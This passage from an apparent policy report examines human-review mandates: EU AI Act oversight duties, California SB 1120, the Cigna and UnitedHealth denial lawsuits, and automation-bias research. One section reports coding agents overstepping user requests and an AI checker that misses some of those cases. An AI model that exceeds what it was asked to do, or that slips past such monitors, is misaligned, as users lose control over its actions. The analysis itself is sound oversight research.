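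AESIA also recommends that in high-risk uses a person should usually validate each action before it takes effect, "even if the volume of actions is high". The guide sets no limit on workload, so an agency that followed this advice with too few staff would make rubber-stamping likely. The guide also advises recording both what the system proposed and what the person finally did, which is more useful because an inspector could at least see how often the two differed.

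A European standard could carry more legal weight. A vendor that follows a harmonized standard published in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers. The German standards body DIN published a draft on human oversight, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), in August and took comments until 7 October. The draft covers some of the main things that Article 14 leaves open, with sections on "reaction timeframe", "overload and conflict", "testing for automation bias" and keeping biometric reviewers independent of each other.

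The draft is unlikely to settle how long Marta should spend on an application. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes it as not specific to any sector and intended mainly for organizations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. A standard that has to work for both pumps and recruiters can require vendors to consider overload, but it can hardly set a maximum number of files for a reviewer.

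In October 2025, the European standards organizations CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted a faster procedure for delayed AI standards. If national members approve a draft at the comment stage, the organizations can skip the final vote and deal with comments in the next version. If they use this procedure for the human oversight draft, objections that it is too weak might not change anything until vendors have begun to rely on it.

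The Commission must also issue guidelines on Articles 14 and 26. The guidelines could cover staffing in more detail, since they will address employers as well as vendors.

### Checklists or experiments

Even a detailed standard needs a way to check whether a company has met it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes methods ranging from checklists to experiments.

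A checklist turns the law into items that an auditor can tick. Their examples include whether the overseer has been made aware of automation bias and adequately trained, and whether there is a stop button. Such an audit is cheap and catches a company that has done nothing, but Marta's employer could meet all three requirements without changing her routine. A longer list would help only to a limited extent, because there is no obvious end to the skills and working conditions that an auditor might add.

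In an experiment, overseers monitor the system for a set time, and researchers record whether the overseers detect bad outputs, step in when necessary and override accurately. A company could also compare several interfaces or ways of organizing the work. Experiments measure what the act is supposed to achieve, but Langer and colleagues warn that they require money and people who know how to run them. The results may not carry over from one workplace to another, and it is unclear whether a company should repeat the test after every software update or change of staff.

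A small test also gives only a rough estimate of how many errors a reviewer catches. If a reviewer catches nine out of ten planted errors, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true detection rate runs from about 56 percent to over 99 percent. With 90 out of 100, it narrows to between 82 and 95 percent. A company could use real errors instead of planted ones, but if the system were wrong 2 percent of the time, it would need about 5,000 cases to find 100 errors, and someone would have to work out the right answer in every case. The test must also include many correct outputs, since a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error.

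Some decisions have no agreed right answer to test a reviewer against. Doctors can plant an insulin dose that any competent colleague would reject, but experienced recruiters may disagree about whether applicant 21 should have ranked above applicant 20. Fairness is even harder to test because it has several definitions that a system cannot satisfy all at once. Langer and colleagues add that without testable standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, especially if the company can justify it afterward. This vagueness might also hurt small businesses, which can't afford a compliance department to tell them whether they are following the law.

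They suggest combining the methods, for instance by running an experiment when a checklist gives unclear results. This would save money, but it would miss the worst cases. Marta's employer would clearly pass the checklist, so no experiment would follow. It would be better to decide whether to test based on how much harm an undetected error could do, or on signs that nobody is reading the files.

### Two narrower American duties

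California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits health insurers from letting software deny, delay or modify care on the ground that it is medically unnecessary. A licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues involved, must decide whether the care is medically necessary after reviewing and considering the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's medical history and the individual circumstances.

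SB 1120 is stricter than Article 14 of the AI Act because it requires a clinician to do the review and lists what the clinician must consider, whereas Article 14 requires the vendor to make review possible. SB 1120 also concentrates review on the decisions that hurt patients. If software could lawfully approve 85 percent of 10,000 requests by itself, the insurer's clinicians would have to read 1,500 files instead of 10,000.

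But the statute sets no minimum time for the physician's review either. An insurer's software could recommend a denial and draft the reasons, leaving a physician to sign. The insurer would then cite the signature as evidence that the physician had made the decision. To prove otherwise, a regulator would need to know what the physician opened and for how long, and the insurer holds that information.

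Patients are still better off than Marta's applicants. They know that the insurer refused the treatment, and California law requires the insurer to give the treating provider the name and telephone number of the professional responsible. Patients can also seek an independent medical review, which can overturn a bad denial by finding that the treatment was necessary, but it doesn't determine whether the insurer's physician read the file.

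The US government's rule for its own AI is broader and vaguer. In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sent agencies a memorandum, M-25-21, on "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. OMB told agencies to train the people who operate these systems, provide suitable human oversight and, where appropriate, give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply or stop using the system, although an agency's chief AI officer could grant waivers.

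Agencies can also try to avoid the duty by arguing that a score was only one input among several, not the "principal basis" for a decision. The agency that uses the system largely judges its own compliance. OMB and government auditors can ask questions, but someone denied a benefit generally can't sue an agency just for disobeying an OMB memorandum and would have to challenge the decision itself under some other law.

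### Who could prove a breach

For each of these duties, it is much easier to prove that a person or a function was missing than that a person wasn't paying attention:

| Duty | Who could act | Easier to prove | Harder to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14, general duty | National authorities, or the EU's AI Office for some systems | The software has no override | The design did not enable "effective" oversight |
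| Article 14, biometric check | The same authorities | Only one person confirmed a match | The second reviewer copied the first |
| Article 26 | The same authorities | The overseer had no training or authority | The overseer had too little time |
| SB 1120 | State health insurance regulators | Software issued a denial by itself | The clinician signed without considering the file |
| M-25-21 | The agency itself, OMB and government auditors | The agency provided no human oversight | The oversight was unsuitable |

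A rejected applicant can complain to the authorities under the AI Act but cannot claim a fixed sum for each violation, as people who get unlawful robocalls can under the TCPA. The applicant also cannot tell how long Marta spent on the file. The Omnibus lets public bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, obtain documents they need for their work through the national authority. Those documents may show how oversight was supposed to work but not what happened on a particular day.

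In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a discussion on a Commission web forum, Phiri (2026) describes a clinician who overrides a confident AI recommendation. Phiri asks whether the hospital could show, six months later, what the clinician saw, which version of the model was running and whether intervention was still possible. Phiri thinks that many organizations can show that someone recorded an override, but far fewer can reconstruct the rest. This is one practitioner's impression, and Phiri promotes a framework for keeping such records. But even if that impression is wrong, some of these facts exist only at the moment of decision, as another participant, Royce Priem, points out, and nobody can recover them later if the system doesn't capture them then.

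Remy Wehrung, also in the discussion, expects companies to use AI agents to collect this evidence because people could not do it at the necessary scale. An agent could record when a reviewer opened a file, but that record would not show whether the reviewer had thought about it. Someone would also have to oversee the agent.

Marta's case would be easier to prove than the clinician's. If the logs record what she did on the screen, they should show 280 rejections at the same second and no opened applications, which would be strong evidence that she reviewed nobody. But her employer could answer that Article 26 required it to assign a trained person with authority and support, and that it did. The regulator would then have to persuade a court that the duty to assign oversight includes making sure the person does it.

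## What human reviewers do in practice

A log could show that Marta opened none of the applications, but not whether a more careful recruiter would have chosen better people. The evidence that human reviewers improve decisions is mixed, though lawmakers who require human review assume they do. People often accept a machine's mistakes, and when they overrule it, they sometimes replace a sound recommendation with their own prejudice.

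### Professionals with a biased adviser

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment on people who make hiring and lending decisions for a living. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each made twelve choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if someone they picked had done well.

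The researchers compared three groups:

- 460 professionals decided alone.
- 474 saw grades from a "fair" AI model, which ignored gender and nationality.
- 477 saw grades from a "generic" model, which used both. It strongly favored men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

They told people in the generic group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

Working alone, the professionals favored women over men and Germans over Italians. With the fair model, the gender bias disappeared but the nationality bias did not. With the generic model, they discriminated against both women and Italians. They were just as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one, so the warning does not seem to have made them more cautious. That is discouraging for the part of the AI Act's Article 14 that relies on overseers being aware of their own bias.

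Yet the professionals did not follow either model blindly. When a model put one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, barely more than chance. Most would have earned more by always taking the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore call the result algorithm aversion, meaning distrust of a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. The generic model's bias still affected their choices. A change in one choice in twenty is hard for any single recruiter to notice, but over thousands of choices it can shift who gets hired.

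The experiment may overstate the problem somewhat. The generic model was more accurate (over 91 percent versus under 85 percent in the researchers' check), so the professionals had a financial reason to use it. But real recruiters also have employers who want good hires. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 participants, the professionals put their company's interests ahead of their own views of fairness when the two conflicted.

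Other researchers have found much stronger compliance. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues had 528 people screen résumés for 16 occupations with the help of simulated AI models. Without AI, or with a neutral model, participants chose candidates of all races at equal rates. When the model's recommendations favored one race, participants favored it too, in up to 90 percent of cases. The researchers had matched the résumés for quality, which may explain the difference from the European result. Someone choosing between two equally good candidates has no particular reason to reject the software's recommendation, while the bankers and recruiters could see differences in education, income and interview scores.

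Psychologists have known for decades that people rely on machines in this way. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, students watching simulated flight instruments missed 41 percent of the events that an automated aid failed to flag, compared with 3 percent for students without the aid. Practice does not reliably correct this. The Parliament Magazine describes a later experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

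### Cigna's batch denials

Unlike participants in an experiment, doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, had an employer that counted how many cases they cleared each month, according to a March 2023 investigation by ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, and The Capitol Forum. Using internal documents, the reporters found that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

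The process, called PxDx (for "procedure to diagnosis"), worked like this in the reporters' account:

1. Cigna drew up a list of tests and treatments, with the diagnoses that justified each one.
2. Software compared every incoming claim for those treatments with the list.
3. If the codes matched, Cigna paid. If they did not, the software marked the claim for denial as "not medically necessary".
4. A company doctor, called a medical director, signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

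One former Cigna doctor told the reporters that it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time", or a fifth of a second per claim, so some batches apparently went faster than the average. One medical director refused 121,000 claims in two months. Reviewing them for five minutes each would have taken about five years of full-time work. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how many such cases they had cleared.

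In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list, and it later did. It had estimated that it would refuse more than 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying, and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refused claim. Former executives said that an ordinary denial, in which a nurse and a doctor look at the claim, can cost a few hundred dollars to process, so the plan made financial sense only if the doctor did almost nothing.

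Cigna responded that the story was "riddled with factual errors". It said PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures and uses simple code matching, with no algorithm or AI. Cigna said it automatically pays 94 percent of the claims that go through PxDx. It also said that no patient goes without care because the review happens after treatment, and that a doctor's office can resubmit a claim with a corrected code. Cigna added that its medical directors have no incentive to deny claims. It sends a physician no more than 50 claims at a time for individual review, according to Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*.

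The 94 percent figure describes claims that the software paid without a doctor's review. It is a fair answer to the charge that Cigna built the software to refuse everything, but it doesn't show how doctors treated the remaining claims. If the 300,000 denials were the other 6 percent, about 5 million claims went through PxDx in those two months.

Cigna's best argument for quick reviews is that when a plan covers a test only for certain diagnoses, a doctor can check two codes and would gain little from reading the whole file. This is plausible for many claims, but it fails when the code misses something important. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had a $350 blood test for suspected vitamin D deficiency. The test confirmed the deficiency, but Cigna refused to pay. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden had no previously documented deficiency, although documenting one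 would normally have required a test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read his medical record and ruled that the test had been necessary. This is only one case, so it doesn't show how often such denials happened.

### The Cigna lawsuit

Several Cigna customers sued in federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd dismissed their claim for unpaid benefits and removed three of the six named plaintiffs for lack of standing. He let the other three argue that Cigna had breached its duty to plan members, and let some of them also sue under California's unfair-competition law. Courthouse News reports that he reasoned that having a medical director merely push the button "conflicts with the plain language of the plan." But a judge at that stage must assume the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so Drozd did not find that Cigna's doctors had worked this way.

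In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using the process "to determine whether claims for certain services are medically necessary". Cigna counts the medical director's sign-off as part of that process, so the admission doesn't concede that software decided alone. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a filing by both sides, the company called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It said medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. The plaintiffs call the same step "superficial rubber-stamping".

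By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and two named plaintiffs remained. In their *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides asked for a March 2027 deadline to finish arguing whether the case can proceed as a class action. No court had yet ruled on how long the doctors took or whether their reviews were lawful. If the documents include time records, the case could produce a rare public measurement of how long human reviewers spend on automated decisions.

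### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

In the Cigna case, both sides agree that software picked out the claims and doctors approved the denials. UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, disputes even what role its software played. Its subsidiary naviHealth built nH Predict, which compares a patient leaving the hospital with about six million others in a database and projects how many days of further care the patient will need. Families of older patients sued in Minnesota in November 2023, alleging that the company cut off payment for nursing-home rehabilitation based on these projections instead of doctors' judgment.

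UnitedHealth responds that the lawsuit rests on a "faulty premise" because the company does not use nH Predict to make coverage decisions. In the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), the judge declined to settle that question so early in the case. She ordered the company to hand over documents on how the tool works and whether it was "designed to supplant physician decision-making". She also ordered it to disclose how it evaluated and paid the coordinators and medical directors who recommended how much care patients should get.

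The surviving claims are about contracts. UnitedHealth stated in its coverage documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, so the plaintiffs have to show that it broke that promise. They must request class-action status by 31 December 2026, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, under the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026).

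The most quoted number in the dispute is a "90 percent error rate". Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, traces it to the plaintiffs' allegation that about 90 percent of denials were reversed when patients appealed. The plaintiffs also allege that only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed. Out of 100,000 denials, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals. The other 99,800 patients never appealed, so on these figures alone the error rate could be anywhere from 0.18 percent to nearly 100 percent. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make 90 percent an overestimate for denials as a whole. Even so, 180 reversals in 200 appeals is a bad result for whoever first reviewed those cases.

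Two other pieces of evidence are more informative about what the staff did. US Senate investigators reported in October 2024 that the company's denial rate for care after a hospital stay had more than doubled since it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. That fits the plaintiffs' theory, but it would also fit if the company had simply become stricter. Potter, a former insurance executive who now criticizes the industry, cites press reports that internal naviHealth documents set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1 percent of the projected days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline.

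If that target applied to each patient, a coordinator with a 20-day projection would have had less than five hours of leeway. If it applied to the caseload average, coordinators had more room for individual judgment but still had to offset every longer stay with a shorter one. In either case, employees who thought the software was wrong had a personal reason not to say so.

### Poland's profiling of the unemployed

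Polish employment offices left a national count of how often officials changed a computer's result, which is a rarer kind of record. From 2014, the offices assigned each unemployed person one of three profiles, which determined what help that person could get. A clerk entered information such as age, sex, education, disability and time out of work, and asked about the person's situation. Software then computed the profile. The offices had the least to offer people in the third profile, whom the software classified as furthest from finding a job.

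The software's result was formally only a suggestion that the clerk could change. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, reported that clerks changed it in 0.58 percent of cases. Jędrzej Niklas, who studied the system, attributed the low rate to lack of time, fear of how supervisors would react, and a belief that the computer was objective.

The count leaves out anything a clerk did before the software produced its result. A clerk who thought someone belonged in a different profile could have phrased a question or entered an answer so that the software computed that profile, and the statistics would have shown no override. So clerks may have had more influence than 0.58 percent suggests, but nobody could have checked that influence.

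Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the system in June 2018 because a ministerial regulation, rather than a statute, determined which personal data the offices could collect. The government abolished profiling in 2019, so no court had to decide whether a human was really making the decisions when clerks changed six in a thousand.

### Why a low override rate proves little

The Polish figure suggests careless review but does not prove it. If the software was almost always right, a clerk who read every file carefully would also have changed very few results.

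Suppose software decides 1,000 cases and gets 2 percent of them wrong, which is 20 errors. An attentive reviewer catches 80 percent of the errors, and an inattentive one catches 10 percent. For now, assume that neither of them overrules a correct decision. The last column adds an attentive reviewer who works with better software:

| | Attentive reviewer | Inattentive reviewer | Attentive reviewer, better software |
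|---|---|---|---|
| Software's error rate | 2% | 2% | 0.25% |
| Errors in 1,000 cases | 20 | 20 | 2.5 |
| Errors caught | 16 | 2 | 2 |
| Errors missed | 4 | 18 | 0.5 |
| Override rate | 1.6% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

All three override rates are low, and the last two are identical. Yet in one of those two cases the reviewer is failing and 18 people get a wrong decision, while in the other the reviewer is doing well and hardly anyone does. A regulator who knows only the override rate cannot distinguish the two cases.

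A higher override rate isn't necessarily better either. If the attentive reviewer working with the original software also overruled 1 percent of the 980 correct decisions, that would add about 10 errors. The override rate would rise to 2.6 percent, which would look more diligent, but about 14 decisions would be wrong instead of 4. If the reviewer overruled more than about 1.6 percent of the correct decisions, the review would create more errors than it removed. The professionals in the European experiment disagreed with their AI models nearly half the time and still passed on the bias.

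An employer can learn much more by planting test cases. If it mixes 50 cases with known errors into the 1,000 and blocks them from taking effect, the attentive reviewer should catch about 40 and the inattentive one about 5. Ten planted errors would nearly always be enough to tell these two apart, but telling a good reviewer from a slightly better one would take many more.

The planted cases also make it possible to estimate how many errors the software made. If a reviewer catches 80 percent of planted errors and overrides 16 real decisions, the software probably made about 16 ÷ 0.8 = 20 errors. The inattentive reviewer, who catches 10 percent and overrides 2, gives the same estimate, 2 ÷ 0.1 = 20. The override rates alone would not have shown that the software performed about equally well in both cases. An estimate based on only two overrides is unreliable, and both estimates assume that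 the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones and that neither reviewer overrules correct decisions.

Airports have used this method for years. Security software adds the image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag and tells the screener afterward that it was a test. This avoids the problem of reviewers knowing they are being tested, because the image appears during a normal shift.

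Planted errors can still make reviewers look better than they are, because people are better at finding targets when targets are more common. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one in a hundred did. Planting 50 errors in the example raises the share of wrong cases from 2 percent to almost 7 percent. An employer could reduce this distortion by planting a few errors each week over several months.

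The same finding implies that as software improves and its errors become rarer, the people checking it may get worse at noticing those that remain.

### What users of coding agents approve

Software developers now face this problem many times a day. AI coding agents write and run programs on a user's computer, and many ask for permission before they change a file or run a command. Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported that users of its agent Claude Code approved 93 percent of these requests.

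As with the Polish clerks, that number has two possible explanations. Most commands a coding agent runs are harmless, so a careful user would approve nearly all of them. But a user who has just approved fifty harmless commands is also likely to approve the next one without reading it. We can't judge the users without knowing how many of the approved actions were dangerous, and the figure doesn't show that. Anthropic was concerned enough about approval fatigue to change the product.

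Anthropic's first change was to have the agent ask for permission less often. In October 2025 it introduced a sandbox, which limits the files and internet addresses the agent can reach and lets it act within those limits without asking. The company said this cut permission requests by 84 percent in its own use.

Auto mode, introduced in March 2026, went further and gave most of the remaining decisions to another AI model, which checks risky actions before they run and blocks those that seem dangerous or go beyond what the user asked for. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent stops and asks the user what to do. In Anthropic's tests, the checker wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of ordinary actions. It missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent.

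A miss rate of 17 percent would be alarming in a checker that replaced careful people, but it might be an improvement on people who click "yes" from habit. To compare the checker with a typical user, we would need to know how many of the same 52 actions that user would have approved, which a planted test could measure.

Users had already been making a similar change on their own. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic reported that new users of Claude Code let it act without asking in about 20 percent of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. In Baum and Laux's terms, they had changed from gates to switches, approving fewer individual steps and intervening when something looked wrong. The higher interruption rate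 suggests that these users had not simply stopped watching, though it does not prove that their oversight was better.

### When reviewers improve decisions

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by a little under a quarter of a standard deviation. The combination tended to beat both when people were better at the task than the AI, but adding a person usually made the results worse when the AI was better. Human review therefore seems most promising where the reviewer has information the software lacks.

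Child-protection workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate, with the help of a risk score that software computes from government records. The workers also consider what the caller alleges, which the score leaves out. For a time, a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overruling it could require a supervisor's approval.

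The same workers also reduced a racial gap. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2022) studied four years of their decisions and calculated that following the software alone would have produced a 20-point gap between the investigation rates for reports about Black and white children. With the workers' decisions, the gap was 9 points. This is nearly the opposite of the European result, in which professionals adopted a model's bias, but the Allegheny workers had real information about each family, while the bankers and recruiters saw only six traits of each person. The smaller gap does not prove that each decision was better.

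Even with good information, reviewers need time to read it. Internal dashboards at Cigna from early 2022 showed that doctors had about four minutes to decide whether to approve an expensive treatment in advance, according to an article republished by PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for public health insurance. A former medical director recalled colleagues objecting that four minutes was not enough "if you want to do a good job".

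More time alone does not solve the problem. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors, all trained in using AI, 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. Half of the doctors received advice that contained deliberate errors on three of the cases. Those doctors had more than twelve minutes per case and the relevant facts in front of them, but the bad advice still misled them, and they scored 73 percent on average, against 85 percent for the others.

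Reviewers also need an easy way to overrule the system. In an experiment reported in *Bias in the Loop*, Jacob Beck and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check an AI system's suggestions. Participants who had to correct the errors they flagged accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to flag them. Corrections added work only when participants disagreed with the system, so agreeing was quicker. The result supports Sterz and colleagues' worry about reviewers who must file a report after each override.

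Feedback on outcomes might also help. The professionals in the European experiment complained that they never learned whether their decisions, or the AI's, had turned out well. A loan officer can eventually find out which borrowers repaid, but a recruiter never sees how rejected applicants would have done, so even a conscientious recruiter may repeat the same mistake for years.

Unlike the first reviewer, the outside doctor who overturned van Terheyden's denial examined his individual case, had his medical record, and did not work for Cigna. But that review happened only because van Terheyden kept appealing. Cigna estimated in an internal document that 5 percent of people would appeal a PxDx denial. At that rate, about 15,000 of the 300,000 denials would get a second review, and the other 285,000 would stand with only the first doctor's signature.

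## How to draft a human-involvement requirement that holds

A legislature that wants the first reviewer's signature to matter has to decide what that reviewer is there to do. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine roles that a person can play in an automated process, including correcting errors, giving reasons, slowing things down, taking the blame and simply keeping a job. It argues that these roles need different powers. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result, while someone who explains decisions needs to know how the machine reached them but need not be able to change them.

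The FCC never settled whether human involvement by clicker agents was meant to slow mass calling or to add human judgment. A limit on calls per hour would have slowed calling without any clickers, and clickers needed to hear people's complaints to exercise judgment.

The drafting choices below assume that the reviewer is there to catch errors, which seems to be the main purpose of most of the AI laws described above.

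### Which decisions to cover

A law can define the decisions it covers by the technique used to make them or by their effect on people. The autodialer definition depended on a component, the number generator, and stopped covering most mass calling once companies switched to dialing from lists. The restriction on artificial voices, which depends on what the listener hears, has lasted better. Likewise, a rule about every refusal of medical treatment would survive a change of software, while a rule about refusals by "machine learning" might not.

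Breadth has a cost in certainty, since a rule about effects may also cover a manager with a spreadsheet.

A broad requirement can also lose political support. In October 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on automated discipline and firing because he found its rules overly broad, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025). A year later he signed a successor, SB 947. One version of that bill required an independent human investigation whenever an employer used software "to assist" in a discipline or firing decision, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The signed law requires a human to corroborate the decision only when the employer "primarily relies" on the software, as Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports. The California Chamber of Commerce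 still opposed it, citing compliance costs and possible penalties.

The narrower wording may have helped the bill survive, but it makes the oversight duty depend on how much the employer relied on the software. An employer that fires a driver over a software score and a manager's vague impression can say that it relied on the score only in part, and so avoid both the ban on relying solely on software and the duty to corroborate.

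A better compromise is to define the covered decisions by their effect and exempt a list of harmless tools. A company that wants an exemption then has to show that its tool is on the list.

### What the reviewer needs

A rule that requires only a person's presence is easy to check, which is its main advantage. The alternative is to specify what the reviewer must read, what they can change and how much time they get.

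SB 947 partly achieves the first of these. The legislative analysis suggests supervisors' evaluations, personnel files, work samples, peer reviews and witness interviews as evidence. But the reviewer has to compile "corroborating or supporting information" for the decision, and someone who looks only for support will usually find some, since most employees have had a bad evaluation. The law should have required the reviewer to compile evidence against the firing as well, even though that would take longer and mean reading more of the employee's file.

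*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that reviewers judge a case before they see the machine's answer. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, cites experiments in which this order improved people's decisions. He also cites experiments in which explaining an algorithm's output made people trust it more even when it was wrong, so requiring explanations for reviewers could make their oversight worse.

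*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also recommends requiring reviewers to give a written reason whether they agree or disagree with the software. This removes the temptation to agree just to avoid paperwork, but it takes much more time. If a reviewer overrules 20 of 1,000 decisions and needs two minutes to write each reason, explaining only the overrides takes 40 minutes, while explaining all 1,000 decisions takes 33 hours. A legislature could instead require reasons for a random tenth of all decisions, including those where the reviewer agreed, which would take a little over three hours.

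### How many cases, and how to count them

Neither the EU's AI Act nor California's SB 1120 specifies the reviewer's workload, but regulators in other fields have set specific numbers. The US railroad rules that Crootof and colleagues describe allow at most seven colors on a train operator's display and direct designers to keep the operator "in the loop" for at least 30 minutes at a time.

A cap on a reviewer's workload should be set per hour of actual review rather than per day. Suppose lawmakers allow 48 files per reviewer per day, expecting each file to get ten minutes over eight hours. A company could comply by giving its reviewer 48 files, two hours to read them, and other work for the rest of the day, which leaves two and a half minutes per file. A limit of six files per hour of actual review would prevent this.

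Even that limit is crude, because a duplicate request may take one minute to review and a transplant request all afternoon. Companies may also treat the maximum as a quota. A cap also makes review more expensive, and if a legislature won't accept the expense, careful review of some cases is probably better than hurried review of all of them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* similarly proposes that a person decide individual cases only when they exceed a certain value or involve vulnerable people.

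Any published measure of the reviewers' performance also needs a defined unit and period, as the FTC found when telemarketers wanted to average good campaigns with bad ones. If an insurer's reviewers catch 90 percent of 900 errors in orthopedic cases and 30 percent of 100 errors in psychiatric cases, the insurer can truthfully report that they catch 84 percent overall.

Separate figures would reveal the problem, but each would rest on fewer cases, so one bad result should lead to a closer look rather than a fine.

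### Who keeps the records and who sets the numbers

The company that runs the process holds nearly all the evidence about it, so a law can require the company to prove that a review took place. A missing record then counts against the company rather than the person it turned down. But detailed logs also let the employer see every pause a reviewer takes. The employer could use the logs to rush reviewers, so the law should restrict that use.

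Railroad companies must also write down their assumptions about human performance so that they can later compare them with experience. The same duty would suit AI review. If a company had to predict before launch what share of errors its reviewers would catch, such as 80 percent, a regulator could later check that figure.

Crootof and colleagues suggest a safe harbor for a company that gives a well-defended account of what its human is there to do, and fines or a presumption of bad faith for a company that refuses to give one or gives an inaccurate one.

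Technology changes, so someone has to update the definitions and limits. Congress never did this for autodialers, and the FCC's attempts by interpretation ended with *Duguid*. It would be safer to put the duties in the statute, expressly tell an agency to set the numerical limits, and include defaults that apply until it does.

How much detail the agency should write into the requirement depends on the field. Crootof and colleagues contrast the detailed railroad rules with the approaches of two other agencies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission leaves the details to documents such as a 563-page design guide. The Food and Drug Administration gives makers of medical devices more general advice because devices and their users vary so much.

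A drawback of delegation is that the agency can loosen a limit as well as tighten it. In 2025, for example, the FCC asked whether to drop its abandoned-call limit.

### Who pays when the reviewer fails

Requiring a person to oversee a machine makes that person easy to blame when it fails. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses its title term for people who take the blame for a system they barely controlled. They shield the technology from blame, much as a car's crumple zone shields the driver in a crash.

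One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, which newspapers attributed to human error. The operators had shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor. But no instrument directly showed them how much cooling water there was, and the tank they used to estimate it was misleading.

Another is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The local police chief soon said Uber was probably not at fault, but did not rule out charges against the safety driver, who had been looking down. Investigators then found that the software had failed to recognize the pedestrian and that Uber's system had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

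Operators don't always take the blame. When a radiation machine called the Therac-25 overdosed patients in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. Elish suggests this was partly because the accidents became public slowly, after investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer.

Product standards can make unfair blame more likely. If an autopilot meets its certification standard by giving the pilot a specified time to take over, only the pilot can be found at fault when the handover goes badly. Crootof and colleagues found a related gap in a 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act. The draft gave separate duties to the companies that build AI systems and those that use them, but made nobody responsible for how the person and the machine worked together. The final act strengthened the duties of the companies that use AI systems but kept the division.

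Fear of blame can also stop a reviewer from using a power the rules give them. Many US states require doctors to consult a risk score before prescribing opioids. The company behind the score says the score does not replace the doctor's judgment, but a doctor who prescribes to a patient with a high score risks prosecution.

A 2026 California bill, AB 2575, would protect health workers from liability when an AI system causes harm, according to *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age?* (Khan, 2026). *Humans Outside the Loop*, a law journal article, proposes shifting liability more generally away from the person in the loop and toward people outside it. Complete immunity for reviewers would go too far, because someone who never opens the files should answer for that. A law could make the company pay damages and let professional boards discipline clinicians who skip work they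 had time to do.

The legislature must also decide who can sue. The TCPA shows that people will enforce a law if they can collect a fixed sum, but it also exposed companies to uncapped total damages under a definition that judges could not agree on. A fairer design would let people sue over facts that a company can check in advance, such as a missing record, and let a regulator judge the quality of the human review.

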